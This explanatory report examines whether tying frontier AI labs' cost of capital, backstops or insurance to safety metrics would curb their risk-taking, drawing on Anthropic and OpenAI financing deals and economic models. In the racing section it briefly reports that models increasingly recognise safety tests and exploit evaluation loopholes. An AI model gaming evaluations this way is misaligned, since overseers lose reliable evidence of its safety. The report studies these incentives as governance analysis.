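# Whether investor or partner pricing on safety metrics changes risk-taking at frontier AI labs

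## How frontier AI labs are financed and what pricing their safety would mean

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are the leading examples among companies that do little else. The computing equipment they have on order costs far more than they earn, so they rely on shareholders, lenders, cloud companies and chipmakers for money. The return that these backers require, called the cost of capital, normally rises with their chance of losing money. In principle, they could also charge a lab more when its safety record is worse. The question is whether this would change what labs train, test and release.

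A safety metric is a measurement that should track how dangerous a lab's models or practices are, such as an evaluation result, incident count, audit finding or outside rating. Safety-linked pricing is any contract term that ties what a lab pays for capital, computing or insurance to a safety metric. Risk-taking means a lab's choices that raise the chance of serious harm, such as training before controls are ready, shortening tests or releasing a model that failed them.

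No publicly known financing contract of a frontier lab includes safety-linked pricing. A web search for such pricing on 4 December 2026 found no loan, share issue, computing contract or supplier guarantee whose price depends on a lab's safety metric. Private agreements could include such a term without outsiders knowing, and companies redact parts of the contracts they publish. Nobody outside the labs can therefore yet observe how safety-linked pricing works at a frontier lab, and most of the evidence about it is indirect.

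### Where the money comes from

When a company sells shares, it gives buyers part-ownership and never has to pay the money back, but each new share reduces the earlier owners' stake. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. The offering raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, and suppliers and partners including Broadcom, Google's parent Alphabet and Nvidia bought another $26 billion in a separate private sale, according to The Tech Portal. Existing holders sold some of the shares in the public offering, and Anthropic receives nothing from those sales, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Trading opened at $111.50 a share, valuing the company at about $2 trillion, Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over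 $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported.

Anthropic had plenty of cash when it listed. It had raised $141.1 billion from its founding to June 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, and on 30 September it still held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments.

Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. About $94.3 billion of that loss involved no cash spending. It came from revaluing convertible notes, which are loans that the lender may swap for shares, and similar instruments. As the company's valuation rose, the notes became worth more to their holders, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* explains that accounting rules count that gain as the company's loss.

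The closest public parallel to safety-linked pricing is a set of convertible notes whose interest rate depends on Anthropic's revenue. TradingPedia's *Broadcom Lines Up $42B in Chip Financing for Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion of these notes to Broadcom, its chip supplier, to help pay for a five-year, $125.2 billion lease of computing capacity. The notes normally carry 9% interest. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, citing Fortune, reports that if Anthropic misses revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. On the full $42 billion, the extra interest would be about $1.7 billion a year.

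A lab must repay bank loans and bonds with interest. The interest rate is usually a reference rate plus a spread, which lenders measure in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). OpenAI arranged a $4 billion bank credit line in 2024 at an estimated 6% interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI secures $4 billion loan on top of $6.6 billion funding round*. Anthropic was expanding its credit line to $15 billion before its listing, according to AInauten's *Anthropic Finalizing $15 Billion Pre-IPO Credit Facility*, which cites Bloomberg. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi says Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, the ratings that signal a fairly low risk of default.

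The largest sums are in computing contracts. In its filing of 10 November, Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 and much of the rest running to 2045. These contracts work as financing because a supplier builds the capacity first and the lab pays for it over years. Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not it uses the machines. Reuters put that share at about 80% for an earlier total of $518 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. A lab that delays a model for another month of testing therefore owes the same amount with less revenue to pay it, and any charge for poor safety would have to counteract that incentive to release. The money also goes largely into developing models, the activity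 whose risks are at issue. Serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026, and training and research took most of the rest, according to calculations in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

OpenAI is a private company. In early 2026 it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, with $30 billion of that from Nvidia, according to The News' *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?*. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June, but in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing, citing AI safety concerns, according to Saini and Wang's Reuters report, *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*. A few large investors therefore negotiate OpenAI's share price in each funding round, while the market sets Anthropic's share price every trading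 day. Lenders have been wary of accepting OpenAI's shares as security. When talks stalled over a $10 billion loan against its OpenAI stake, the Japanese investor SoftBank offered its own corporate guarantee, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders*.

### How suppliers lend their credit standing

Chip and cloud companies now offer labs backstops, which resemble SoftBank's offer but on a much larger scale. A backstop is a stronger company's promise to pay a lab's debt or lease if the lab does not. Hoffman (2026), in *AI labs flock to the Bank of Jensen*, compares it to a parent co-signing the lease on a first apartment. The supplier pays little or nothing upfront, and lenders accept a lower rate because they can collect from a company with a longer record and steadier income.

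*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study by the research organisation Epoch AI, examines one such deal. Lenders led by the investment firm Apollo committed $34.5 billion to a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists for a single transaction. The vehicle buys racks of Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and gradually repay the debt. The racks serve as collateral, so the lenders can have them sold if the payments stop.

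Of the debt, $6 billion pays one percentage point above US Treasury yields, $24 billion pays 5.75%, and the remaining $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. Broadcom backs only the first two portions, which are also repaid before the third. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and then covers what the lenders it backs are still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The gap between 5.75% and 8.5% gives a rough market price for Broadcom's support, equal to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this as an upper bound because the debt paying 5.75% also has repayment priority.

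Broadcom's promise covers 87% of the debt and would shield those lenders from most of the loss if a serious accident ruined Anthropic. They therefore have little reason to study the lab's safety record or factor it into what they charge. The holders of the unprotected $4.5 billion do have a reason, and so does Broadcom, which has taken on the risk. But Broadcom also earns money from the equipment that Anthropic leases.

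Google provides similar support for buildings. Project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to construct five data centres that the operator Fluidstack will rent for Anthropic's use, and Google protects the lenders against part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. Lenders charge for the risk that Google doesn't cover, so the $3.2 billion of debt on one site, Lake Mariner, still carries 7.75% interest.

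Suppliers have kept enlarging these promises. In October 2026, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to provide $63 billion for Broadcom chips and networking gear that Anthropic will lease (Khaleej Times, *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, 2026). If Anthropic fails to pay and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the amount outstanding, Broadcom covers the difference. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe $9 billion and the lenders would be left $11 billion short. The rating agency Moody's warned that the risk would grow if Broadcom took on several such deals in a short period.

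Nvidia has done the same for OpenAI. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for OpenAI's 20-year lease of a data centre campus in Ohio, which the SoftBank-owned developer SB Energy is building. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia covers the gap between a guaranteed minimum value and whatever the owner can recover by re-letting or selling the site, according to Rooprai and Bautzer in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*. Nvidia's obligation to pay is more remote than that sum suggests. Perera (2026), in *Who Pays First*, finds from the filed contracts that the guarantee for each building starts only when that building is ready for service, and that a missed rent payment must then pass through five stages before Nvidia owes its main payment. By 17 November Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees. It had earlier considered guaranteeing about $250 billion but cut the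 package to answer investors' concerns, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*. A supplier's shareholders can evidently limit how much it guarantees for a lab, though the reported concern here was financial, not about safety.

### Five places where a safety price could sit

Share prices can respond to safety without a contract. If investors came to think that a lab's poor safety record threatened its profits, they would pay less for its shares, and the lab would have to give up more ownership to raise the same sum. In Anthropic's offering of about 980 million shares, each dollar on the share price was worth about $980 million. After a company has sold its shares, however, a fall in the price costs it little until it next sells shares or pays staff with them. Researchers estimate how investors react to news with an event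 study, which measures the share-price move around the news, net of the market's move. At present, investors learn about safety mostly from written warnings rather than metrics. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that an early version of the company's prospectus devoted about 80 of its 261 main pages to risk factors of all kinds.

A safety metric would be easiest to write into a loan's spread, because sustainability-linked loans already provide a model. The interest rate on these loans moves when the borrower meets or misses an environmental or social target, and a lender could replace that target with a safety metric. The amounts may be small. If Anthropic drew its whole $15 billion credit line, an extra 25 basis points would cost it $37.5 million a year, or about five hours of revenue at its pace in the third quarter of 2026.

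Investors can also attach conditions to a tranche, an instalment of an investment paid on a set date or when the company meets a requirement. Google and the chipmaker AMD already tie part of Anthropic's funding to lease obligations or to the commissioning of their equipment. With a safety condition, investors might pay the next instalment in full only after a clean outside audit, or receive more shares for the same money if the audit went badly.

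The fourth place where safety could be priced is the fee for a backstop. Suppliers have tended to take this fee in kind. Google received rights to acquire shares in TeraWulf, the developer of Lake Mariner. Nvidia became the exclusive chip supplier for the first half of the Ohio campus and invested $1.5 billion in its developer, SB Energy. That investment converts to shares at 90% of the offer price if SB Energy goes public. In both cases the shares are in the developer, not the lab. If a supplier raised its fee because of a lab's safety record, the developer would be charged, and the lab would pay more only to the extent that the developer could raise its rent.

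Insurance premiums are the most familiar price on danger, since insurers set them by the losses they expect to cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes that governments require frontier AI companies to carry insurance against catastrophic harm, so that insurers would enforce minimum safety measures. A premium reflects only the losses the policy covers, so the policy's scope matters as much as the rate.

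All five leave the decision with the lab, which can pay the extra and go ahead. A price therefore differs from three blunter tools: covenants, vetoes and refusals to invest. A covenant is a promise in a loan contract whose breach gives the lender rights, such as early repayment, so a lab that breaks one may lose the loan. A veto stops a decision outright and belongs to whoever holds control rights, the legal power to elect directors, veto decisions or replace management. An investor who refuses to invest withdraws the money altogether. These categories can overlap with pricing. A spread of twenty percentage points would effectively be a refusal, and the lenders who balked at SoftBank's loan resumed talks once a guarantee was on offer. But a fund selling its stake after a scandal, or a bank calling in a loan, does not show that labs respond to prices.

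### What has to hold for pricing to work

For a safety price to reduce danger, four things must all be true:

1. The metric tracks danger.
2. The price follows the metric.
3. The price reaches the people who decide what the lab trains and releases.
4. Those people respond by lowering the danger and not by improving the score.

Broadcom's convertible notes meet the equivalent conditions for revenue rather well. Accountants know how to measure revenue, the agreement states the rate that applies if revenue falls short, and Anthropic owes the interest. The obvious way for Anthropic to avoid the higher rate is to sell more, which is what Broadcom wants. *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, by capefearadvisors, quotes Broadcom's disclosure in its filing that use of the capacity is "dependent on Anthropic’s continued commercial success".

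Each condition is harder to meet when the metric measures safety instead of revenue. A lab can report fewer incidents because it had fewer or because it looked less hard for them. Lenders with a backstop have little reason to tie the price to the metric, since someone else bears most of the loss. The charge may fall on a landlord or a special purpose vehicle, or be too small for the people who schedule releases to notice. A lab under pressure to pass a particular test can also train its model to pass it without reducing the underlying danger. Any one of these failures is enough to stop pricing from making labs safer. An accurate metric changes nothing if no money depends on it, and a large charge tied to a poor metric gives labs a financial reason to improve the number without improving safety.

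There are three main views of how pricing safety would affect risk-taking at frontier AI labs. The first is that it restrains labs. In the economic model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), unsafe models cost business customers money, so a developer can charge more for access to a safer one and has a commercial reason to invest in safety. The opposing view is that investors push labs toward risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes how a young company that grows more slowly than it promised can lose its backers. The third view is that pricing works only where the law makes labs pay for harm, because much of the damage would fall on people outside the contract and the company would not pay for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this kind of harm, called an externality, as a market failure.

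## The case that cheaper capital for safer labs would reduce risk-taking

Investors can give a lab that must keep raising capital a financial reason to be safer by charging safer labs less for it. They can start without waiting for a new law. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who could control the pace of frontier AI, counts investors among the groups that could act and notes that the largest asset managers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds hold trillions of dollars in exposure to the technology.

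*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) estimates that 1% of assets under management is about $330 billion. The philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy allocated $46 million to AI safety in 2023, although a caveat in the paper is that the two sums are not comparable. Investors could also put $330 billion into responsible AI projects without making capital any cheaper for a careful lab than for a careless one.

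Large funds own shares in most big companies, so an accident at one AI lab could cost them more through their other holdings than through the lab itself. This gives them a reason to care about accidents that the lab's founders don't have. Suppose the stock market is worth $75 trillion and a cyberattack by AI agents takes 1% off it. Shareholders lose $750 billion, half the value of a lab worth $1.5 trillion. A fund with shares across the market should be willing to give up some of the lab's profit to avoid that loss, and could pay more for shares in a safer lab. But each fund bears only part of the loss, so each would rather other funds paid the higher price.

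Institutional investors have begun to discuss their role in AI governance. *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, April 2026) draws on 60 interviews and six roundtables, where 62 investors from 12 countries in Europe, North America and Asia discussed which aims and actions they could pursue and what would help them. Most participants worked in stewardship teams for listed shares, which vote a fund's shares and press company managers to change course. Fund managers, who decide what to pay for a share, were a minority. Anthropic and OpenAI were both private at the time, so the stewardship teams could reach them only through listed backers such as Alphabet and Nvidia. Since Anthropic listed, funds have been able to buy and vote its shares.

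PRI, an investor network that promotes responsible investment, points to the World Benchmarking Alliance's coalition on ethical AI as an example of investors using their capital to press for lower AI risk. Investors who also wanted to charge for the risk would need information that many lack. Partnership on AI's *Investors need better information about how companies are using AI* describes investors struggling to judge how AI's effects and risks will affect a company's profits. A podcast episode, *The Responsibility of Investing*, describes a growing gap between investors' awareness and their capability.

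Venture capital firms have a similar problem. In a survey from a project that Project Liberty Institute helped lead, nine in ten firms saw a financial opportunity in responsible AI, but they also pointed to a lack of shared definitions and practical frameworks. Firms can report an opportunity without committing any money, so the answers do not show how much less they would charge a safer company.

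*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors with deep access to a lab's non-public information check its safety claims. *AI Governance through Markets* calls for a standard disclosure format, partly to prevent "safety washing", in which a company appears to comply but changes little. Investors are already putting money into AI without these tools. *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) cites a survey of 800 institutions managing over $17 trillion, of which 96% were actively investing in AI-related opportunities.

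### Why customers might pay for safety

Investors would reward safety out of self-interest if safer models earned more. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* works out when they would. In its model, one provider sells access to an AI system to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that want a customer service chatbot. The chatbot saves each agency money, but it may give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would hurt the agency's reputation. An agency can reduce such accidents by training the chatbot on its own safety examples or by paying the provider for a system that is already safer.

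The provider moves first and decides how much to spend on safety. It then bargains with each agency over the fee, the agencies add their own safety training, and finally they compete for customers. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is:

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained system, and *b* is the extra cost of the accidents that training can prevent. The agency collects *k* safety examples and the provider collects *n*. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general examples are less useful to a particular agency than its own. If ρ = 0.5, for example, 10,000 examples from the provider help an agency as much as 100 of its own. The exponent β measures how quickly accidents become rarer as examples accumulate.

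Each agency decides how much safety training is worth paying for and tops up the provider's training to that level. This target rises with the cost of accidents, *b*, and the size of the market. If β = 1, the target is proportional to the square root of *b*, so quadrupling the cost of accidents would double the amount of training agencies want.

The provider can charge for safety because its examples save the agencies the expense of collecting their own. This means customer demand doesn't always make AI safer. As long as the provider contributes less than the agencies' target, each agency cuts its own effort by exactly as much as the provider adds, so the finished chatbot is no safer than before. Total safety rises only when the provider exceeds the target. A provider with many customers is more likely to exceed it, because it pays for the examples once and earns a fee on them from every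 agency.

An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so competition leads each agency to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. But having more rivals also leaves each agency with less profit to protect, which lowers its safety target.

The provider may spend too little, because bargaining leaves it with only part of the value it creates. Suppose it keeps half of that value, charges a subscription, and ρ is again 0.5. As long as the agencies still do some safety training themselves, the provider collects only a quarter as many examples as would maximise the whole industry's profit. The shortfall is worse if the provider charges by the amount of text processed, as AI companies commonly do when they sell access to other businesses.

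Competition from rivals lowers a provider's fees but doesn't change how much safety it supplies, as long as customers find it costly to switch. Free models that anyone can download, however, generally reduce the total amount of safety training, because an agency that uses one has only its own to rely on.

All of this concerns accidents that embarrass the customer or cost it money. The paper leaves out catastrophic risks, and it assumes that AI doesn't let one company drive its competitors out of the market. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that gives fewer wrong answers, but it has little reason to pay extra for one that is harder for a criminal to use against a hospital. Customers' willingness to pay could therefore make some kinds of safety profitable for investors, but probably not the kinds that matter most at the frontier.

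### When caution pays

A lab that cares only about its shareholders' wealth would choose caution when

interest saved + gain in share value > profit lost to delay + cost of meeting the metric

The share price already reflects interest bills and lost sales, so applying this rule carelessly would count them twice. The gain in share value here therefore includes only the part that comes from investors expecting fewer costly accidents or accepting a lower return from a safer lab.

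A hypothetical lab has $36 billion of debt, close to the $34.5 billion that lenders committed for Anthropic's chips. A lender offers to cut the interest rate by five basis points, a normal size for a sustainability-linked loan, if the lab spends another month testing its next model. Epoch AI put Anthropic's annualized revenue at more than $47 billion in May 2026, or nearly $4 billion a month. Labs do not publish the profit they expect from a release, so this example assumes that the new model would add a quarter to revenue of that size, about $1 billion a month, and that the lab would keep half of the increase after the cost of serving customers. It also assumes that the extra tests and an outside audit would cost $50 million.

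| Item | Working | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Interest saved | 0.05% of $36 billion | $18 million a year |
| Profit lost to one month's delay | half of $1 billion | $500 million |
| Cost of meeting the metric | assumed | $50 million |
| Gain from a 1% rise in share value | 1% of $1.5 trillion | $15 billion |

In its first year, the loan discount covers about 3% of the $550 million cost. Even if the lab kept the discount for five years without repaying any debt, it would save only $90 million. The result does not depend much on how valuable the new model is. If the model added only $200 million a month to revenue, the delay and the tests would cost $150 million, more than eight times the annual saving.

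To cover the $550 million within a year, the discount would have to be about 153 basis points. Lenders do charge rates that differ by that much depending on whether a supplier guarantees the debt. On $36 billion, the interest gap between the guaranteed and unguaranteed parts of Anthropic's chip debt would be worth up to $990 million a year. A supplier that gave its guarantee only to labs with a clean audit would therefore have far more influence than a bank adjusting its spread. According to Epoch AI, the lenders are releasing the chip money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, and a safety metric could be checked at each stage.

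The share price matters far more than either. A rise of about 0.04% would cover the cost of the delay, and a 1% rise would cover it 27 times over. But if investors dislike the delay, a 1% fall would cancel out more than 800 years of the loan discount. Whether pricing restrains this lab therefore depends almost entirely on which way its shares move when it takes longer over testing. Anthropic listed too recently to have much share price history. Ordinary daily trading moves share prices by much more than 0.04%, so an event study could not detect a reaction that small, even if it were enough to change the lab's decision.

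The lab gets only a fraction of the $15 billion, and shareholders receive the rest. If the lab sold $30 billion of new shares in a year, a 1% higher price would bring in an extra $300 million, which is less than the delay would cost. An executive who thinks mainly about the company's cash would release the model on time, but one who owns a lot of its shares would wait.

### How investors who refuse to hold a company raise its cost of capital

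*The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) gives the standard explanation of how investors' ethical preferences could change what companies do. In its model, green investors refuse to hold shares in polluting companies, so ordinary investors, who will hold any share, have to hold all of them. Each ordinary investor then bears more of the same risk and accepts it only at a lower share price. A lower price for the same expected profits means a higher return for the buyer and a higher cost of capital for the company.

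In the model, a polluter can pay a fixed sum to clean up, after which green investors will buy its shares. It cleans up if the rise in its share price is worth more than the clean-up costs. This is the rule from the previous section, with "cleaning up" in place of "meeting the metric". With numbers described in the paper as realistic, no polluter reformed until green investors controlled more than 20% of the money in the market. At the time, they held at most 10%.

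A textbook portfolio model, in which investors weigh expected return against variance, gives the approximate size of the effect for a single lab:

rise in required return ≈ P × v × s × x/(1 − x) × (1 − r²)

*P* is the extra return that investors expect from the stock market over a safe asset. *v* is the variance of the lab's shares divided by the market's, and *s* is the lab's fraction of total market value. *x* is the fraction of all wealth owned by investors who refuse to hold an unsafe lab, and *r* is the correlation between the lab's shares and the rest of the market. The effect is small when the correlation is high, because the remaining investors can then make room for the lab's shares by selling others with much the same risk.

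For a lab worth $1.5 trillion in a $75 trillion market, *s* is 2%. Suppose *P* is 5%, *v* is 10 and *r* is 0.6. If investors with a tenth of all wealth refuse to hold the lab while it fails a safety metric, its required return rises by about 7 basis points. Applied to the whole $1.5 trillion, that increase costs shareholders about $1.07 billion a year.

Whether this would persuade the lab depends on how often it must be cautious. Investors who come back because a lab has become safer would leave again if it stopped being cautious, so a lasting gain in share value requires lasting caution. If the lab releases two models a year and delays each by a month, at $550 million per delay, caution costs $1.1 billion a year, almost exactly what the lab gains when a tenth of investors care. If the correlation were 0.9 instead of 0.6, investors with about 28% of all wealth would have to refuse to invest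 before caution broke even. These figures are rough, but they put the threshold near the 20% in Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, which is many more investors than a few ethical funds but well short of the whole market.

### Whether the effect is too small, or makes things worse

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, argue that divestment, the sale of shares on ethical grounds, barely changes the cost of capital. They show that its effect depends on how much money the ethical investors have, how much of the economy they avoid, and how closely the avoided shares move with the rest. Using data on actual holdings, they put the effect at less than one basis point. To raise the avoided companies' cost of capital by one percentage point, ethical investors would need more than 80% of all investable wealth. They also find no detectable effect on the cost of capital of companies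 whose standing on environmental, social and governance (ESG) criteria changed.

Some evidence points to larger effects. Hong and Kacperczyk (2009), in *The Price of Sin*, studied American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies, which many pension funds and endowments avoid. These companies' shares returned about three percentage points a year more than those of comparable companies, as one would expect if having fewer buyers had lowered their prices. The extra return could also compensate investors for the risk of lawsuits, particularly against tobacco companies, so avoidance by ethical investors may explain only part of it.

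A frontier lab's shares are also likely to be more volatile, and less correlated with the rest of the market, than those of the broad groups of companies behind Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate. Both differences make investors harder to replace. But plenty of other investors currently want to lend to labs. Epoch AI found that lenders had provided nearly $50 billion for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, and concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing. A lab with that many willing lenders can turn down one that ties its interest rate to safety.

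Berk and van Binsbergen advise socially conscious investors to buy shares and use their votes to change company policy. Their result is therefore an argument against relying on price, and it leaves open whether owners could restrain a lab through control rights. It also applies more to a minority of investors excluding a company than to a contract, because a lender that writes a safety metric into a loan decides how much the spread changes, though it risks losing the business to a cheaper rival.

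In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, Hartzmark and Shue examine what happens to a company's emissions when its financing becomes cheaper or more expensive. They rank large companies by greenhouse gas emissions relative to revenue and compare the cleanest fifth, mostly service businesses such as insurers, with the dirtiest fifth, which includes heavy industry and power companies. The dirtiest fifth emits about 260 times as much per dollar of revenue. To identify changes in financing costs, they use measures such as share returns in a company's industry and signs of financial distress.

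Cheaper capital barely changed clean companies' emissions, which were already low, while more expensive capital made dirty companies pollute more. A plausible reason is that a company short of money keeps its old equipment running for the immediate cash and postpones buying cleaner equipment that would pay off only over many years. Making capital cheaper for clean companies and more expensive for dirty ones is bad for the climate because dirty companies emit so much more. A clean company that eliminated its emissions would help less than a dirty one of the same size that cut its emissions by 1%.

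If a poor safety score made a lab's capital much more expensive, the lab might cut spending on testing, whose benefits are distant and hard to see, and release its next model early to bring in revenue. The danger would be greatest for a lab already short of cash.

The companies in Hartzmark and Shue's data, however, mostly faced higher capital costs for reasons unrelated to any effort they made to clean up. A steel company whose borrowing costs rise because its whole industry is doing badly cannot lower them by fitting a filter. Under safety-linked pricing, a lab could lower its capital costs by improving its safety. In the theoretical model in *Socially Responsible Divestment* (Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier, 2022), investors who refuse to hold any company in a harmful industry withhold capital from all of them, including those that try to improve. Investors who instead hold the companies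 that take corrective action give each company a reason to take it, which can reduce harm more than a blanket boycott.

Cheaper capital would also have to go to the labs with the most room to improve. Hartzmark and Shue find that sustainable investors mainly reward clean companies for trivial reductions in emissions, and a discount for the lab with the best safety record could repeat that mistake. Basing the discount on each lab's own improvement would avoid this problem, but a lab could then gain by starting from a poor score.

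Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier also point out a drawback of their approach, which is that a harmful company with more investors can expand. This may be a bigger problem for AI than for heavy industry. A steel company's new plant is usually cleaner than its old one, but a lab's next model is usually more capable than its last and could do more damage if its safeguards failed. A discount of one percentage point on $36 billion would save a lab $360 million a year. The lab could spend that money on building its next model faster, unless the loan restricted how it could be used.

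## The case that investor pressure increases risk-taking

Investors can also push a lab to take more risk, even if none of them wants an accident. Shareholders keep the gains when a gamble succeeds and leave part of the loss to lenders when it fails. A lab that is racing its rivals may use cheaper funding to move faster. A lab about to miss a financial target may cut its testing, because outsiders are slow to notice. The first two arguments come mainly from economic theory, while the third has evidence from decades of accident records in other industries.

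### Gambling with lenders' money

Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose what they paid for their shares but do not have to repay the company's debts. Jensen and Meckling (1976) compare this to playing poker with money borrowed at a fixed interest rate when the player can lose only a small stake of his own. They point out that nobody would lend $100 million to a company whose owner had put in $10,000. Economists call the problem risk-shifting, because the company moves risk onto its lenders after borrowing from them.

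Suppose a lab must repay $40 billion in a year and can release its next model in one of two ways that cost the same. After a careful release, the lab will be worth either $50 billion or $70 billion, with equal chances. After a hasty release, it will be worth $100 billion if all goes well or $10 billion if a serious failure drives customers away, again with equal chances.

| Average outcome | Careful release | Hasty release |
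|---|---|---|
| Value of the whole company | $60 billion | $55 billion |
| Lenders receive | $40 billion | $25 billion |
| Shareholders receive | $20 billion | $30 billion |

The hasty release is worse overall by $5 billion, yet shareholders prefer it. If it succeeds, they keep everything above the $40 billion debt. If it fails, they get nothing and the lenders lose $30 billion. With *S* for the value of the shares, *B* for the value of the debt, *V* for the value of the whole company, and 1 and 2 for the careful and hasty releases:

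S₂ − S₁ = (B₁ − B₂) − (V₁ − V₂)

Shareholders gain what the lenders lose ($15 billion) minus the fall in the company's total value ($5 billion), which leaves $10 billion.

Lenders can anticipate this. If they expect a hasty release, they will lend only $25 billion against a promise to repay $40 billion, because that is all the promise is worth to them. In Jensen and Meckling's analysis, the owner who borrows then bears the $5 billion loss, and would have chosen the careful release if he had used his own money.

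To borrow the full $40 billion, ignoring interest, this lab would have to promise to repay $70 billion. Lenders would receive $70 billion after a success and $10 billion after a failure, an average of $40 billion. But a debt that large leaves shareholders no reason to be careful, because a careful release produces a company worth at most $70 billion, all of which would go to the lenders. If lenders demand a larger repayment because they expect recklessness, they therefore make recklessness more likely.

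Safety-linked pricing could solve this problem, because the charge would depend on what the lab did. If the lab owed $40 billion after a careful release and $70 billion after a hasty one, its shareholders would receive $20 billion on average from care and $15 billion from haste, so they would choose care. But the lenders would have to be able to tell the two releases apart, and in this example haste would have to add more than $20 billion to the repayment to change the shareholders' minds. A five-basis-point change in the interest rate on $40 billion comes to $20 million a year, a thousandth of the penalty needed.

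Risk-shifting is strongest when a company's debts are large relative to its value, which is not true of Anthropic today. The chip financing and convertible notes described earlier total at most about 7% of the company's value when it began trading, so its shareholders have far more to lose than its lenders. That would change if the share price collapsed, because the company would still owe most of its computing commitments. Convertible notes also weaken one of the usual checks on risk-taking, because Broadcom could swap its notes for shares and profit from a big success, while an ordinary lender would gain nothing from one.

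### Racing with cheaper computing

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager model a race between AI developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning depends on its performance relative to its rivals'. A disaster cancels the prize and harms every developer. The model concerns the price of computing, but cheaper capital has much the same effect on a lab that spends most of what it raises on computing.

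Each developer produces performance *p* and safety *s* as follows:

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

*X_p* and *X_s* are the amounts of computing the developer uses for performance and safety, and *A* and *B* measure how productive it is at each. Safety, *s*, is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so *s* = 9 means nine-to-one odds, or a 90% chance. The exponents α and β show how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing. The exponent θ shows how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

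If the developers are identical and computing gets cheaper for all of them, safety falls when θ is greater than α/β and rises when it is smaller. For example, if α and β are both 0.5 and a developer responds by quadrupling what it spends on each activity, the odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 4^(α − θβ). If θ is 1.5, odds of nine to one fall to about 6.4 to one, and the chance of avoiding disaster drops from 90% to 86%. If θ is 0.5, the chance rises to 93%.

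When θ is high, making computing more expensive for everyone reduces danger, because developers cut performance by more than safety. Plentiful capital increases it. Nobody has established whether θ is high for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite an encouraging 2022 finding that language models' helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as the models grew. More recent evidence is less encouraging. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report* that safety testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognise that they are in a test and exploit loopholes in evaluations. That suggests a higher θ, though checking that a model is safe is not quite the same as making it safe.

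Unless θ is low, a small discount for a single developer also makes a disaster more likely, because the developer spends more of the savings on performance and its rivals try to keep up. A very large discount makes a disaster less likely, because the developer gets so far ahead that it can stop worrying about competition and spend heavily on safety. But this result assumes that the prize for winning has a fixed value. A real lab usually earns more from a better model even when it has no close rival, so it might keep putting its savings into performance.

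Charging safer labs less for capital gives a discount to the most safety-conscious developer. In the model, whether that developer is the better one to favour depends on why it is cautious. It is if it believes safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If the two developers differ only a little, the discount often reduces safety.

If the cautious developer is cautious only because it expects to lose more from a disaster, it is often better to give the discount to its careless rival. Discounting the cautious developer makes the rival cut corners to catch up. If the rival gets the discount instead, its lead relieves some of that pressure, and the cautious developer is less inclined to sacrifice safety when it falls behind.

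These results are a reason for caution about unconditional discounts, which a developer keeps whatever it does next. Under safety-linked pricing, a lab would lose the discount if its metric worsened. Jensen and colleagues leave the study of discounts given in return for a safety commitment to later work. They also tested their claims by computing outcomes under many sets of assumptions, rather than by mathematical proof. In their comparisons of unequal developers, the favoured one pays half as much for computing as its rival. A few basis points off a loan is far too little to give one lab a lead the others couldn't close, although the harm from so small a discount would also be tiny.

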